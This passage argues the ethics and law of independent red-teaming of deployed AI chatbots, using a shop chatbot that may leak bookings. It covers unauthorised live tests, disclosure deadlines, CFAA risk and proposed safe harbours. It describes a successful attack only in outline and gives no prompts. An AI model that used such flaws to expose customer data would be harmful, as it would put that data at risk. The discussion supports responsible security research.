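Running a live test without permission doesn't protect users, even if they are in danger now. If the shop's chatbot is revealing bookings, each day spent waiting for permission may expose more people. But they need the shop to repair the chatbot or switch it off, and the researcher can ask for that without running a test. If she sends the shop the request that made her copy fail, the shop can try it on two invented customers in a few minutes. She can also tell the booking service, which has its own reasons to protect the data.

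Private reporting works only if the recipient acts. Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. That is a long time for customers whose data may be leaking, so a serious flaw calls for a shorter deadline. When the deadline passes, the researcher can publish what she found in her own copy of the chatbot, without the text of the attack, and warn customers that the real chatbot may have the same problem.

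Publishing findings has its own legal risks. Albert and colleagues describe a case in which Boston's transit authority argued that students would violate the CFAA by giving a talk about how to ride the subway for free. The judge doubted that a talk to an audience was the kind of "transmission" the Act prohibits, but the case settled without a ruling.

The case is harder when an owner dismisses the offline result as unrealistic and also refuses a live test. The researcher can't prove the owner wrong. She can offer to watch while the owner runs the test, or propose a test with two invented customers and a limit of ten probes. If the owner rejects these offers too, it has given the public little reason to believe its denial, and she can say so. Requiring the owner's permission may still leave a dangerous product in use.

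Attackers will not ask for permission. Longpre and colleagues point out that the present rules may deter careful researchers while doing little to stop criminals. That should persuade owners to allow more testing, but it doesn't make an unauthorised test harmless. If a researcher exposes a customer's booking, the harm to the customer is no smaller because a criminal might have exposed it later.

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by testing systems they run themselves. Longpre and colleagues found that much outside research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly because people could download them and did not risk losing an account. But a downloaded model lacks the filters and connected services of the real product, and many leading models are not available to download. The researchers also wanted to test deployed systems, because those are the ones that could harm millions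 of users.

Wider safe harbours would therefore help more than any of the other replies. They would let researchers test real products while leaving the decision to people entitled to make it. Longpre and colleagues want protection to depend on a researcher's behaviour rather than her identity, so a criminal who steals data would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher. In a dispute, the facts would be checked afterwards.

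They also suggest that universities and non-profit organisations could approve researchers on a developer's behalf. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The developer would then have less say over who tests its system, unless it could choose only organisations that were unlikely to criticise it.

Voluntary promises will always leave gaps in products like the shop's chatbot, because a researcher is unprotected if even one supplier refuses to make one. A law could cover all four companies and protect research on harmful outputs as well as security flaws. It would have to be narrow, because it would permit tests that some owners had refused. Lawmakers could start by permitting tests that use only the researcher's own accounts and invented data, send a limited number of requests, and stop as soon as anyone else's information appears.
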